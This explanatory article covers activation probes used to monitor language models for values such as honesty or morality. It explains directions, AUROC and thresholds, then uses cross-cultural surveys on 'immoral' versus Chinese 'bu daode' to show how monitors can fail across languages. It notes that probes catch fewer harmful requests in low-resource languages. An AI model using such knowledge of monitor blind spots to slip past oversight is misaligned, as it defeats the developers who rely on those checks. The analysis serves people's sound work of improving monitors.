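# Can one internal direction represent a value that languages divide differently?

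## Words, values and directions inside a language model

Activation monitoring means supervising a language model by measuring its internal state while it runs. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers, and uses the result to choose the next piece of text. Researchers have found that some concepts, such as harmfulness and honesty, correspond roughly to directions in the space of those numbers. A developer who has a direction for deception can measure how far the model's activity points along it during a conversation and flag high measurements.

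Researchers label such directions with words, usually English ones. Linguists and cross-cultural psychologists have found that words for values often match only partly across languages. Two words that a dictionary gives as equivalents can share their central examples but differ over others. A direction that tracks what English speakers mean by a word may therefore miss some of what speakers of another language mean by its translation, even in a model that handles both languages well. How much this matters depends on how researchers find the direction, how a monitor uses it, and how much the words differ in meaning.

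### From activations to a direction

A model first breaks its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called its activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations as encoding a model's internal state in a form that is opaque to humans.

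If an activation had only two numbers, one could draw it as an arrow on a sheet of paper. A direction is another arrow in the same space, one that stands for a concept. The simplest way to find it is the difference in means. A researcher collects texts that show the concept and contrasting texts that do not, runs both sets through the model, averages the activations of each set, and subtracts:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

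Suppose the honest texts average (3, 2) and the deceptive ones average (1, 1). Then v = (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1). The subtraction tends to cancel whatever the two sets have in common, such as subject or style, and leaves in v whatever differs between them, including differences the researcher didn't intend.

To score a new text, we compare its activation with v. The dot product multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, so an activation of (2, 2) scores 2×2 + 2×1 = 6. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both arrows, which gives about 0.95 here on a scale from −1 to 1. Doubling the activation to (4, 4) doubles the dot product but doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on the angle between the arrows.

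The choice of negative texts matters as much as the choice of positive ones. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) computes directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites from about two million machine-written stories, and treats each direction as defined by the pair rather than by a single concept. In its example, a direction for calm mostly runs from unpleasant to pleasant when calm is compared with the average of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, but isolates something closer to calm itself when the comparison is with anxiety. Value words have the same problem, and working across languages adds to it because a word and its translation may have different natural opposites.

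A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that detects a concept from a model's activations. It can use a difference in means or weights fitted to labelled examples. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model is writing, which shifts the output towards the concept. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered the model Qwen3-8B towards overclaiming, its response to a request to argue for its own merits included the sentence "I am the ultimate genius." Unlike probing, which only measures activations, steering gives causal evidence that a direction affects output. But it does not show that the direction classifies borderline texts the way a speaker of any particular language would.

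### Thresholds, and how to grade a probe

A probe's score can trigger an alarm only after someone sets a threshold. To judge a probe before then, researchers often use AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting every score by the same amount does not change it.

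A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still perform poorly as a monitor. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious real-world harm. Mean AUROC on outside datasets was above 0.91. But when they set the threshold so that 1% of low-stakes conversations triggered a false alarm, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor they compared it with, which used far more compute, caught 55%. They recommend using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases on for further checking.

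A good AUROC also doesn't determine the direction precisely, because many different directions can separate the same easy examples. Scherbakov and colleagues computed directions from only eight stories on each side of a contrast, and these separated new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model. Yet two directions computed from different sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47.

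### Monitors in use

Developers already run probes on live systems. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests that would help a cyber-attack. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because they add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, which has to compute its activations anyway. Having a second language model check every conversation could double that cost.

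They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack 2. False alarms on ordinary traffic count most because attacks are rare and a monitor that interrupts ordinary users is useless. The threshold therefore depends on their judgement of which mistakes are tolerable and on the scores of the one body of text it was fitted to.

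OpenAI deployed two of its GPT-5.6 models with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer during generation, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. But Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) say in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that several problems still keep probes from wide adoption. Their own probe scores every token against a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless sessions.

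These systems mostly target misuse and danger. A value monitor applies the same methods to honesty, loyalty or fairness, using one or more probes to track a value or its violation. The 1,036 contrasts of Scherbakov and colleagues include many such values. Truthfulness against lying and loyalty against betrayal were among the slowest 5% of pairs to settle on a stable direction in all three models tested, and all six pairs in the group for honour, shame and "facework" fell in the slowest third. The stories on the two sides of such pairs tend to use similar words, so subtracting one side from the other leaves a smaller difference.

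### Words, concepts and values

Words, concepts and values are easy to confuse. A word is a form in a particular language, and it may have several senses. Hungarian *hét*, for example, means both "seven" and "week". A concept is a way of sorting cases, so two people share the concept of a lie to the extent that they agree on what counts as one. A value is something people consider good and worth upholding. Two people can agree exactly on which acts are loyal but disagree about how much loyalty matters, and a community can value a quality that its language has no single word for.

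A value monitor involves a word, a value and a direction. Its developer cares about a value, picks a word for it, and builds a probe from examples that somebody has sorted. What the probe can detect depends on how those examples were sorted. Speakers of another language might sort them differently, but translating the probe's label into their language would not change the probe.

Words in two languages can be related in four ways that matter here. The examples come from *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020).

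Sometimes the two words express the same concept. English *five* and Spanish *cinco* name the same number, and the counting system fixes the meaning of each, so *five* relates to *ten* almost exactly as *cinco* relates to *diez*.

Two words partially overlap when they share some central examples but not others. English *impressed* is clearly positive, while Italian speakers rate its usual translation, *impressionato*, as relatively more negative. Someone who collected English examples of being impressed, translated them and kept the labels would gather mostly cases that both words cover, and would miss the borderline cases where they differ.

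One word may also correspond to several in another language. Some languages use a single word for ice and snow where English has two, and languages of cold climates are more likely to separate them. A direction built from the broad word will respond to both substances, so an English speaker will find that it merges things that should be separate. If the direction is built from "snow" instead, it will miss ice, which the broad word also covers.

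Finally, some words, such as *fjord* and *sabbath*, have no single-word equivalent in many languages. Speakers can still explain the idea in a phrase, and they often borrow the word. But a developer who wants native speakers to label examples cannot simply give them a word and ask whether it applies.

### How well meanings line up in general

Thompson and colleagues measured alignment for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from the contexts in which a word appears, here mainly in each language's Wikipedia. For each word, they found its 100 nearest neighbours in one language, translated them, and measured how well the word's closeness to each neighbour correlated between the two languages. They repeated this starting from the other language and averaged the two correlations. English *beautiful*, for example,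 is close to *colourful*, *love* and *delicate*, but French *beau* is much further from the French words for those three, which lowers the alignment.

Number words, words for time and common kinship terms aligned best, scoring from 0.49 to 0.84. *Dog* scored 0.37, *sad* 0.32 and *move* only 0.14. Even two different collections of English texts had an average alignment of only 0.53. By that standard *sad* aligns fairly well, though clearly less than it would if every language had the same word with a different spelling. Words aligned better between culturally similar societies, even after controlling for geography and shared linguistic ancestry.

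It is uncertain how far this applies to values. The researchers chose words that should be highly translatable, so their results probably overstate the alignment of words with subtler meanings. On the other hand, cultural similarity predicted alignment best for words about food and drink, time, animals and the body, and did not reliably predict it for words about emotion and cognition. Their measure also reflects usage, so it can show a difference between two populations that share a concept but write about different things. Its correlation with human ratings of translation similarity was real but modest, at 0.33 for Dutch and English and 0.29 for Japanese and English.

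They found no link between alignment and concreteness either. But *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023), a later comparison of 35 languages, reports that concrete meanings vary less across languages than abstract ones. If that is right, words for values are among those whose meanings vary more. Both studies find that meanings diverge with geographical and cultural distance, so at least part of the mismatch is systematic rather than measurement noise.

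### Two kinds of universalism

Someone who believes in universal concepts may mean either of two claims, and evidence against one can leave the other standing.

Whole-concept universalism holds that people everywhere have the same ready-made concepts and that each language supplies names for them. Thompson and colleagues quote a strong version of this view, that "humans invent words that label their concepts". Applied to values, it implies a universal concept inventory, in which every language has words for the same values and translation changes only the label. A developer who builds an honesty monitor in English and uses it for Swahili without consulting Swahili speakers is acting as if this were true.

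Component universalism makes the weaker claim that people build word meanings from a shared stock of simpler elements, though the words themselves can differ from language to language. The best-known proposal for these elements is the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's set of semantic primes. Partial overlap is expected on this view, since two words can share most of their elements and differ in one. Thompson and colleagues found evidence against strong whole-concept universalism for much of the everyday vocabulary, but they say explicitly that they have not ruled out universal components.

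Suppose a model represents a complex concept by adding up directions for its components, which may not be true. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be components of equal length at right angles to one another. If the direction for a word in one language is 3*a* + *b*, and the direction for its translation is 3*a* + *c*, the cosine between them is 0.9. The two directions will give similar scores to most texts, because most of the variation is in *a*. They will give different scores to a text in which *b* is present and *c* is absent, and such texts may be the ones over which speakers of the two languages disagree. So even if component universalism is correct, it doesn't justify using one direction for both words. It suggests monitoring the components and combining them differently for each language.

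### What a monitor assumes when it changes language

A monitor built in one language and used in another relies on assumptions about the labels, the direction and the threshold, each of which can fail separately.

The labels assumption is that the same examples count as instances of the concept in both languages. A carried-over label is one a text received in its original language and kept in translation. A native label comes from speakers who judge a text in their own language with their own word. The assumption holds to the extent that the two labels agree, and much published work on probes cannot test it. Scherbakov and colleagues gave their story generators a one- or two-sentence description of each contrast and had them write stories from it in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German. A direction computed without one of these languages separated the stories in that language almost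 perfectly, with median AUROC of 0.997 to 0.999. The models evidently represent the described contrast in much the same way in all five languages. This result does not show whether Russian speakers would apply their own word to the same stories, because nobody asked them.

Cleaning the data can hide the problem further. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how much was at stake in each text, and discarded texts with middling ratings or low confidence. They acknowledge that "high-stakes" is fuzzy and subjective. Removing unclear cases is sensible when training a classifier, but if two languages draw a boundary in different places, one would look for the difference in those cases.

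The direction assumption is that the same vector separates positive from negative examples in both languages. The evidence for it depends heavily on which negative examples are used. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, took a harmfulness direction from ten widely written languages and tested it in 23, including low-resource languages such as Yoruba and Khmer, which have little text available for training models. It still separated harmful from harmless requests, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) repeated this kind of test with harmless requests worded like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this change lowered AUROC by 0.003 in English and by 0.276 in low-resource languages, and checks on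 translation quality made bad translation an unlikely explanation. A direction that looked universal had relied, in the low-resource languages, on differences that were easier to detect than harm.

Directions from different languages can differ even when they separate the examples very well. In the story experiment, a direction from one language and a direction from the other four had a median cosine of about 0.95. At that cosine, each unit vector has a component of length 0.31 perpendicular to the other. Sampling error probably explains only some of this difference, since directions from separate mixed-language samples of 250 stories per side had a cosine of about 0.99. The rest could reflect a difference in meaning, or merely other differences between, say, Mandarin and German prose.

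The threshold assumption is that the same score means the same thing in both languages. For example, a probe might give harmful English texts scores between 5 and 9 and harmless ones scores between 0 and 3, with the threshold at 4. In a second language, harmful texts might score between 2 and 3.5 and harmless ones between −2 and 1. AUROC would be 1.0 in each language, but the probe would flag none of the harmful texts in the second. Aziz and colleagues found a milder version of this in all three models they studied. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along the harmfulness direction, though still mostly above harmless ones. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely written languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Resetting the threshold with one or two examples of each kind from the new language often noticeably improved the probe's classifications.

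That repair is easy, and a developer can also re-estimate a direction with more and harder examples. Both repairs assume the labels are correct. Aziz and colleagues graded their probe against the benchmark's harmful and harmless labels in every language, which is reasonable for requests that nearly everyone would call harmful but much less so for a word like *fair* or *loyal*. If the English labels are kept when the texts are translated, a probe that applies the English concept perfectly to Mandarin will score an AUROC of 1.0, even if Mandarin speakers would have sorted the same texts differently.

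## "Immoral" in English and bu daode in Chinese

Dictionaries treat English *immoral* and Chinese *bu daode* (不道德) as equivalents, but speakers apply them to quite different acts. *Daode* is the usual translation of "moral" or "morality", and *bu* means "not". In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel, Guan and colleagues asked people in North America, Australia, Hong Kong and mainland China which acts the two words describe. Most Western students called killing a person immoral, but few called spitting in the street immoral. Most students in Beijing applied *bu daode* to spitting, and fewer than half applied it to killing.

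This pair of words matters for monitoring because researchers already look for a direction that represents morality in general. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) applied one such method to multilingual models in several languages, including Chinese. Buchtel and colleagues collected labels from native speakers, which much of the work on probes lacks.

### Checking the translation

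The contrast would mean little if *bu daode* were a bad translation of *immoral*, so the researchers checked the translation. Dictionaries supported it, as did official writing on moral education in mainland China and Taiwan. The researchers also surveyed 47 bilingual Chinese students at a university in Hong Kong. Of the 16 who wrote their own translation of *immoral*, 15 wrote *bu daode* and one wrote a variant of it. The other 31 chose between *bu daode* and another dictionary equivalent, *xie'e de* (邪恶的), which can also mean "evil", and all of them chose *bu daode*.

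A developer who asked bilingual speakers to check the label on an immorality probe would probably get the same answer. But the survey asked for the closest Chinese word, and people can agree on which word is closest even if it isn't very close.

### The examples that come to mind

In the first study, just over 600 university students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". They gave 1,259 usable examples, which research assistants sorted into 46 categories.

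Stealing was the most frequent category in both Western cities, with 18% of the examples in Vancouver and 14% in Melbourne, and killing made the top ten in both. In Shanghai, the most frequent categories were littering (8%) and spitting (7%). In Beijing, neglect of one's duties to one's parents, breaches of law or public civility, betrayal and adultery each accounted for 6%. Buchtel (2023) later noted in *Moral disciplining provides a satisfying explanation for Chinese lay concepts of immorality* that killing came up once in more than 600 examples from the two mainland cities. Stealing and lying made the top ten in all five cities, so the words share some central examples.

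When people come up with their own examples, they give the ones they think of first, so the examples are weaker evidence of what a word means than they may seem. Someone might leave out killing because few people know a killer, yet readily agree that the word applies to it.

### Sorting the same 26 acts

The second study dealt with this by giving everyone the same list of 26 acts from the most frequent categories. The participants were 191 students in Canada and Australia, 188 in Hong Kong and 101 in Beijing. For each act they chose "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", or "not wrong at all". Here are the percentages who chose "immoral" (*bu daode* in the Chinese version) for ten of the acts.

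| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |
| Stealing someone's belongings | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| Intentionally hurting another person | 76% | 65% | 55% |
| Cheating on a spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% |
| Ethnic prejudice against someone | 65% | 54% | 55% |
| Casual sex with many people | 17% | 76% | 64% |
| Disrespect to one's parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
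| Littering | 20% | 35% | 67% |
| Spitting in the street | 11% | 42% | 70% |
| Talking and laughing loudly in public | 2% | 14% | 60% |

Forty-two percent of the Beijing students called killing immoral. The other 58% all chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", so they objected to the word and did not think killing acceptable. An English speaker might likewise hesitate to call a massacre *rude* while still thinking it wrong.

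Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students see killing as a matter for the law and too extreme to be called *bu daode*. The researchers link this view to Confucian ethics, which focuses on building good character through everyday conduct, and to a legal tradition that kept criminal law separate from morality. That history is consistent with the students' answers, but the surveys did not test whether it explains them.

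Western and Beijing students differed significantly on 15 of the 26 acts, and by 26 percentage points on average. They nearly agreed on some acts, such as cheating on a spouse. Students within each group also disagreed. Among the Beijing students, 30% did not choose *bu daode* for spitting, and 19% of the Western students did not choose *immoral* for killing. A native label that records only the majority's answer leaves out this disagreement.

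A developer might label English descriptions of killing and spitting as most of the Western students would, then have the descriptions translated into Chinese and keep the labels. Both labels would then be the opposite of what most of the Beijing students chose.

### Harm and incivility

The Chinese participants may also have been thinking about harm, and regarded spitting and littering as harmful to society as a whole. The third study tested this by having 128 American adults, 165 adults in mainland China and 150 Beijing students sort the 26 acts again and rate each one for harmfulness and incivility on six-point scales. The sorting results were similar to before. In the two Chinese samples combined, 70% called spitting *bu daode* and 52% called killing *bu daode*, while 7% of the Americans called spitting *immoral* and 90% called killing *immoral*.

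For each participant, the researchers averaged the harm and incivility ratings of the acts that person had called immoral, then subtracted the average ratings of the acts the person had called wrong but not immoral. Among Americans the difference was 1.65 points for harm and 0.69 for incivility. Among Chinese participants it was 0.36 for harm and 0.84 for incivility. Both groups rated immoral acts as more harmful and more uncivil than other wrong acts, but the larger difference was in harm for Americans and in incivility for Chinese participants.

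Correlations across the 26 acts showed a similar pattern. The share of Americans who called an act immoral correlated at 0.92 with its average harm rating. The share of Chinese participants who called an act bu daode correlated at 0.83 with its incivility rating and at only 0.27 with its harm rating. Yet the two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80 between their harm ratings. Chinese participants rated the harmfulness of killing at 5.86 out of 6 on average, almost the same as the Americans' 5.97.

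They agreed much less about incivility, with a correlation of 0.14 between the two countries' ratings. American ratings of harm and incivility were also strongly correlated (0.80), while the Chinese ratings hardly were (0.15). Americans, for example, rated killing 5.02 for incivility, while the Chinese participants rated it 3.95. *Uncivilised* and its translation may therefore overlap only partially as well.

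This could cause trouble for a probe. If harmful and uncivil acts mostly overlap in an English dataset, few examples distinguish harm from incivility. The probe's direction might then track harm, incivility or a mixture, and perform equally well in English whichever it tracks.

### The same word in Hong Kong

Hong Kong students answered in Chinese and saw the same questions as the mainland students, but their examples in the first study resembled the Western ones more. The frequencies of their examples across 46 categories correlated at 0.58 with Melbourne's and 0.40 with Vancouver's. The correlations with Beijing (0.22) and Shanghai (0.15) were too weak to distinguish from zero.

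In the second study, the Hong Kong students fell in between, differing on average by about 14 percentage points from the Western students and 15 from the Beijing students. Most called killing *bu daode* and most did not call spitting *bu daode*, agreeing with the Western majority on both acts. On casual sex, they were much closer to the Beijing students. Buchtel and colleagues attribute this mixture to Hong Kong's combined Chinese and Western heritage, particularly in moral education.

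The choice of Chinese word therefore cannot explain the whole contrast between Beijing and the West. The comparison doesn't hold language perfectly constant, since Cantonese, the main spoken language of Hong Kong, differs from Mandarin, but the participants read and answered in shared written characters. Native labels can thus depend on where annotators come from as well as which language they speak. Chinese-speaking annotators hired in Hong Kong could give killing the opposite majority label from those hired in Beijing.

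### The search for a better translation

A word's meaning depends partly on what speakers contrast it with. Western moral psychology commonly separates moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventions such as table manners. In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) reasoned that if *bu daode* means the same as *immoral*, Chinese speakers should separate it from *bu wenming* (不文明, "uncultured" or "uncivilised") about as sharply as English speakers separate *immoral* from *uncultured*.

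Researchers asked people to list at least five acts that fit a word. In the United States, 60 people received *immoral* and 49 received *uncultured*, while in mainland China, 57 received *bu daode* and 65 received *bu wenming*. Being loud, littering and spitting were the top three items in both Chinese lists, in different orders. The Chinese lists shared seven of their top ten items and 12 of their top 20, while the American lists shared one of their top ten, stealing, and two of their top 20. Killing appeared under *immoral* in 82% of the American answers, but only one Chinese participant listed it under *bu daode*. Lithuanian speakers looked more like the Americans, with three shared items in their top ten.

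The American contrast may be so sharp partly because of the word *uncultured*, which brought to mind swearing, farting and nose-picking. Many English speakers would probably list other things under *uncivilised*, which Americans in the earlier study had considered a good description of killing. But the similarity between the two Chinese lists does not depend on any English word.

Dranseika and colleagues then tried two other possible translations of *immoral*. The first, *bu lunli* (不倫理), comes from a word that academics often use for "ethics". Fifty-two Chinese participants gave examples including insults, fighting, spitting, stealing, unfilial conduct, adultery and incest. Only stealing and adultery also appeared in the American top ten for *immoral*. The acts usually had an identifiable victim, often within the family.

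The other candidate, *bu hefa* (不合法), or "unlawful", came closer to "immoral", with four shared items in the top ten: stealing, rape, killing and cheating. A third of the 58 participants asked about it mentioned killing. But participants also listed traffic offences, drunk driving and tax evasion, none of which was in the American top ten. The overlap may exist simply because the law covers the worst moral wrongs along with much else. The researchers also mention the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued in 1958 that modern Western morality took its form from the idea of law, an argument that would explain the overlap.

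They concluded that neither word translates *immoral*. Chinese divides the meaning of the English word among several words, one mostly for public propriety, another for personal and family relations, and a third for crime. Changing the Chinese label on an immorality probe would therefore replace one mismatch with another.

### A third pattern in Mongolian

The American and Chinese results differ in how much weight people give to harm and incivility, but Mongolian speakers emphasise something else. Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, studied *yos surtakhuun*, a term that Mongolian acquired early in the Soviet era to translate the European idea of morality. *Yos* means rule, custom or the proper way of doing things, and *surtakhuun* roughly means "things that have been taught".

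Forty-nine people, mostly students at the National University of Mongolia, listed acts that were *yos surtakhuungui*, the Mongolian term for "immoral". Disrespect was the most common answer (33%), followed by lying and by disturbing or burdening others (16% each). Two people mentioned killing. A separate group of 46 listed moral acts, and respect was the most common answer (41%). Respect rarely appeared in the American and Chinese lists. Of the 17 most frequent Mongolian items, four were also among the top 17 in the American lists and six in the Chinese lists.

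Speakers of different languages may list the same act for different reasons. A Mongolian acquaintance told Berniūnas that lying is wrong partly because it shows disrespect. An American might list it because it is unfair or harmful. A probe trained on lies would then detect something both speakers condemn, without capturing what either means by the general term.

Berniūnas calls the evidence preliminary. The lists averaged only three items, perhaps because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire, and older people or herders might answer differently. Still, the term was coined to translate "morality", and ordinary speakers now use it mainly for something rather different.

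### Do people condemn different acts, or only name them differently?

Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) avoided the problem of the word *daode* by describing transgressions to 566 students in Shenyang, in north-east China, without using it. For each of three scenarios, the students said whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if their own society and the people they respected accepted it, and whether it would still be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. The researchers counted a yes to all three questions as a strong conviction.

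By that measure, 95% strongly condemned laughing at a disabled person, 91% killing a squirrel, 87% spitting, 72% cheating in an exam and 48% being loud on a bus. None of the scenarios involved killing a person, so the study does not repeat the most striking comparison. But it is still good evidence that Chinese students care about harm, whether or not they would call harmful acts *bu daode*.

For uncivil acts, the difference seems to go beyond vocabulary. *Moralization East and West*, by the same three researchers, reports that Chinese participants strongly moralised uncultured behaviour, while Americans and Lithuanians did not. *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (2023) compared Britain, Spain and China. Participants in all three countries judged people who did certain uncivil acts equally uncivil, but the Chinese participants judged them more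 immoral. This agreement about incivility contrasts with the correlation of 0.14 in the earlier ratings, perhaps because the 26 acts rated there included killing and other crimes, whose incivility Americans and Chinese people rated differently.

Gray and Pratt (2024) argue in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* that perceived harm is the common theme of moral judgment everywhere. In this form of component universalism, people construct perceptions of harm from universal elements such as intention, causation and suffering, and culture influences what they perceive as harmful.

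The Shenyang results partly support it. Students who thought an act caused more suffering were more likely to condemn it strongly, even when the analysis controlled for five other considerations. The coefficient for harm was 0.31, compared with 0.51 for unculturedness. When Buchtel and her colleagues asked people how they would explain to a child why an act was wrong, Americans repeatedly cited harm, even for disgusting acts. Chinese participants talked about character, and those in Hong Kong most often called even the harmful acts disrespectful. Buchtel remarks that Chinese laypeople might just as well claim that all moral norms come down to respect and character.

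Gray and Pratt's theory could correctly explain why people condemn things without predicting how they use the word *bu daode*. In Buchtel and colleagues' third study, perceived harm was only weakly related to that usage. A monitor that measured perceived harm and labeled the result *bu daode* would give killing the highest possible score and spitting a much lower one, which is the reverse of how most Beijing students used the word.

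Buchtel and colleagues leave open whether *immoral* and *bu daode* are the same concept. If a concept is a way of sorting cases, they are two concepts that partly overlap. Someone more interested in a concept's social role might count them as one. In an earlier study that used the same translation, people's moral convictions predicted support for ostracising others about as strongly in China as in America. But Buchtel and colleagues think it would be strange for a community to shun a murderer less than someone who spits. A monitor has to sort cases, so the disagreement over individual acts is a problem for it on either view.

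### A worked example with two features

The toy model below uses simple arithmetic to show what can go wrong when one direction has to represent both words. Its numbers come from the survey of students, and nobody has measured them inside an AI system.

Suppose that a model represents harm and incivility as two features at right angles to each other, and that it does so in the same way in English and Chinese. Treat killing as pure harm, (1, 0), and spitting as pure incivility, (0, 1). Then use the percentages from Western and Beijing students as the weights that each word gives to the two features:

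English *immoral*: e = (0.81, 0.11)

Chinese *bu daode*: c = (0.42, 0.70)

The dot product of e is 0.81 with killing and 0.11 with spitting, matching the Western percentages by design. The dot products of c match the Beijing percentages in the same way. With a threshold of 0.5, e flags only killing and c flags only spitting, as the majority in each group would.

The cosine between the two directions is

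(0.81 × 0.42 + 0.11 × 0.70) / (0.817 × 0.816) ≈ 0.63

which corresponds to an angle of about 51 degrees. The directions have a good deal in common, but they are far from interchangeable.

Now suppose that a developer wants a single probe and averages them:

(e + c) / 2 = (0.615, 0.405)

The averaged probe scores killing at 0.615 and spitting at 0.405, so with a threshold of 0.5 it classifies killing as immoral but not spitting. This matches how the Western majority uses "immoral" for the two acts and is the opposite of how the Beijing majority uses *bu daode*, even though the two languages had equal weight in the average.

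Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At 0.4 the probe flags both acts and at 0.65 it flags neither, so either way it matches each majority on only one act. To match the Beijing majority on both, it would have to score spitting above killing, and no threshold can change the order of the scores. Weighting the directions unequally could change it, but killing still scores higher if the English direction gets more than about 29% of the weight.

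Developers can average the two languages' directions without intending to. If they pool English and Chinese texts and compute a difference in means, with the same proportion of each language among the positive and negative examples, the result is an average of the English and Chinese directions weighted by each language's share of the texts. A mostly English training set therefore gives a direction weighted mostly toward the English one.

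A test with only clear-cut examples would not reveal the problem. An act that is both harmful and uncivil, (1, 1), scores 0.92 on the English direction, 1.12 on the Chinese one and 1.02 on the average. An act that is neither, (0, 0), scores 0 on all three. If every positive example were like the first act and every negative example like the second, all three probes would have an AUROC of 1.0.

Keeping the two directions separate preserves the information that the average loses. If a text scores s₁ on e and s₂ on c, two equations in two unknowns give its harm *h* and its incivility *i*:

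h = (0.70 s₁ − 0.11 s₂) / 0.521

i = (0.81 s₂ − 0.42 s₁) / 0.521

Killing has scores of 0.81 and 0.42, which give harm 1 and incivility 0. Spitting has scores of 0.11 and 0.70, which give harm 0 and incivility 1. The averaged score cannot separate harm from incivility, because a moderately harmful text and a very uncivil one can receive the same number. The arithmetic does not determine what a monitor should do when the two scores disagree.

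In this example, the two directions differ even though they lie in a single plane that the model uses for both languages, so shared features do not guarantee a shared direction. A language may also need more than one direction. The Hong Kong percentages give (0.75, 0.42), which has a cosine of 0.93 with the English direction and 0.87 with the Beijing one. If Mongolian usage depends on respect in a way that harm and incivility cannot express, its direction would point out of the plane, and no combination of the English and Chinese directions would recover it.

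The survey results also suggest that the toy model is too simple. Participants saw some incivility in killing, and they agreed across countries much more about harm than about incivility, so the second axis may differ between the two languages. A straight direction may also be the wrong tool, because Beijing students applied *bu daode* to stealing (56%) and to intentionally hurting someone (55%) more often than to killing (42%). If killing is too extreme for the word, usage rises with harm up to a point and then falls, whereas a score along c keeps rising. One direction with one threshold could not capture that fall, but a monitor that had recovered harm as a separate feature could add an upper limit.

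It is also uncertain whether real models have learned a distinct Chinese direction. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that 13 models generally matched human moral judgments best in English, even when the judgments came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of each language tested.

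## Value directions taken from English material and tested in other languages

Researchers who look for a value direction in several languages usually translate English examples. Most collections of text with moral labels are in English, and translating them costs far less than hiring annotators in every language. But the translations keep the labels given to the English texts, which limits what the results can show about speakers of the other languages.

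### Seven values in 16 languages

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) carried out an early study of this kind in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*. They used Google Translate to translate English datasets for seven values into 15 other languages, ranging from French and Chinese to Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, and kept the original labels. They tested nine models from three families. The training text was about 90% English for LLaMA2-chat, mostly English and Chinese for Qwen-chat, and more evenly mixed for BLOOMZ, with 30% English and 16% Chinese.

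Each dataset consists of pairs of texts, one a positive and one a negative example of the value. For each value and language, Xu and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each text and subtracted the negative texts' mean from the positive texts' mean to get a direction. They then scored new pairs along that direction and counted how often the positive text scored higher. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Here are the contrasts, with the accuracy of the largest BLOOMZ model in English and Vietnamese.

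| Value | Positive text against negative text | English | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Acceptable against unacceptable action | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| Deontology | Reasonable against unreasonable duty or excuse | 91.5% | 88.2% |
| Utilitarianism | More pleasant against less pleasant event | 76.9% | 74.9% |
| Fairness | Sentence that defies a stereotype against one that fits it | 75.9% | 75.9% |
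| Truthfulness | Correct against incorrect answer | 84.1% | 81.9% |
| Toxicity | Inoffensive against offensive text | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| Harmfulness | Harmless against harmful request | 100% | 100% |

Some of these names are broader than the data behind them. "Utilitarianism" here means judging which of two events is more pleasant, such as getting free milkshakes or buying one. The "fairness" data come from StereoSet, a collection of sentences about gender, race, religion and profession. In one pair, a mother doing yardwork is the positive example and a mother cooking in the kitchen is the negative one. A direction computed from such pairs may detect stereotypes, but the test does not show that it would respond to a rigged competition or an unequal division of pay.

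The perfect score for harmfulness is also less impressive than it looks, because the test pairs can differ in subject as well as in harm. One pair contrasts a question about customer segments with a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. Harmless requests worded like harmful ones have proved much harder for probes in low-resource languages.

Still, the models clearly represent something about these contrasts in many languages. The largest BLOOMZ model averaged more than 81% in 10 of the 12 languages in its training text. Even the smallest one scored above 65% in Chichewa, which made up 0.00007% of that text. These figures are slightly high because Xu and colleagues generally reported the best-scoring layer.

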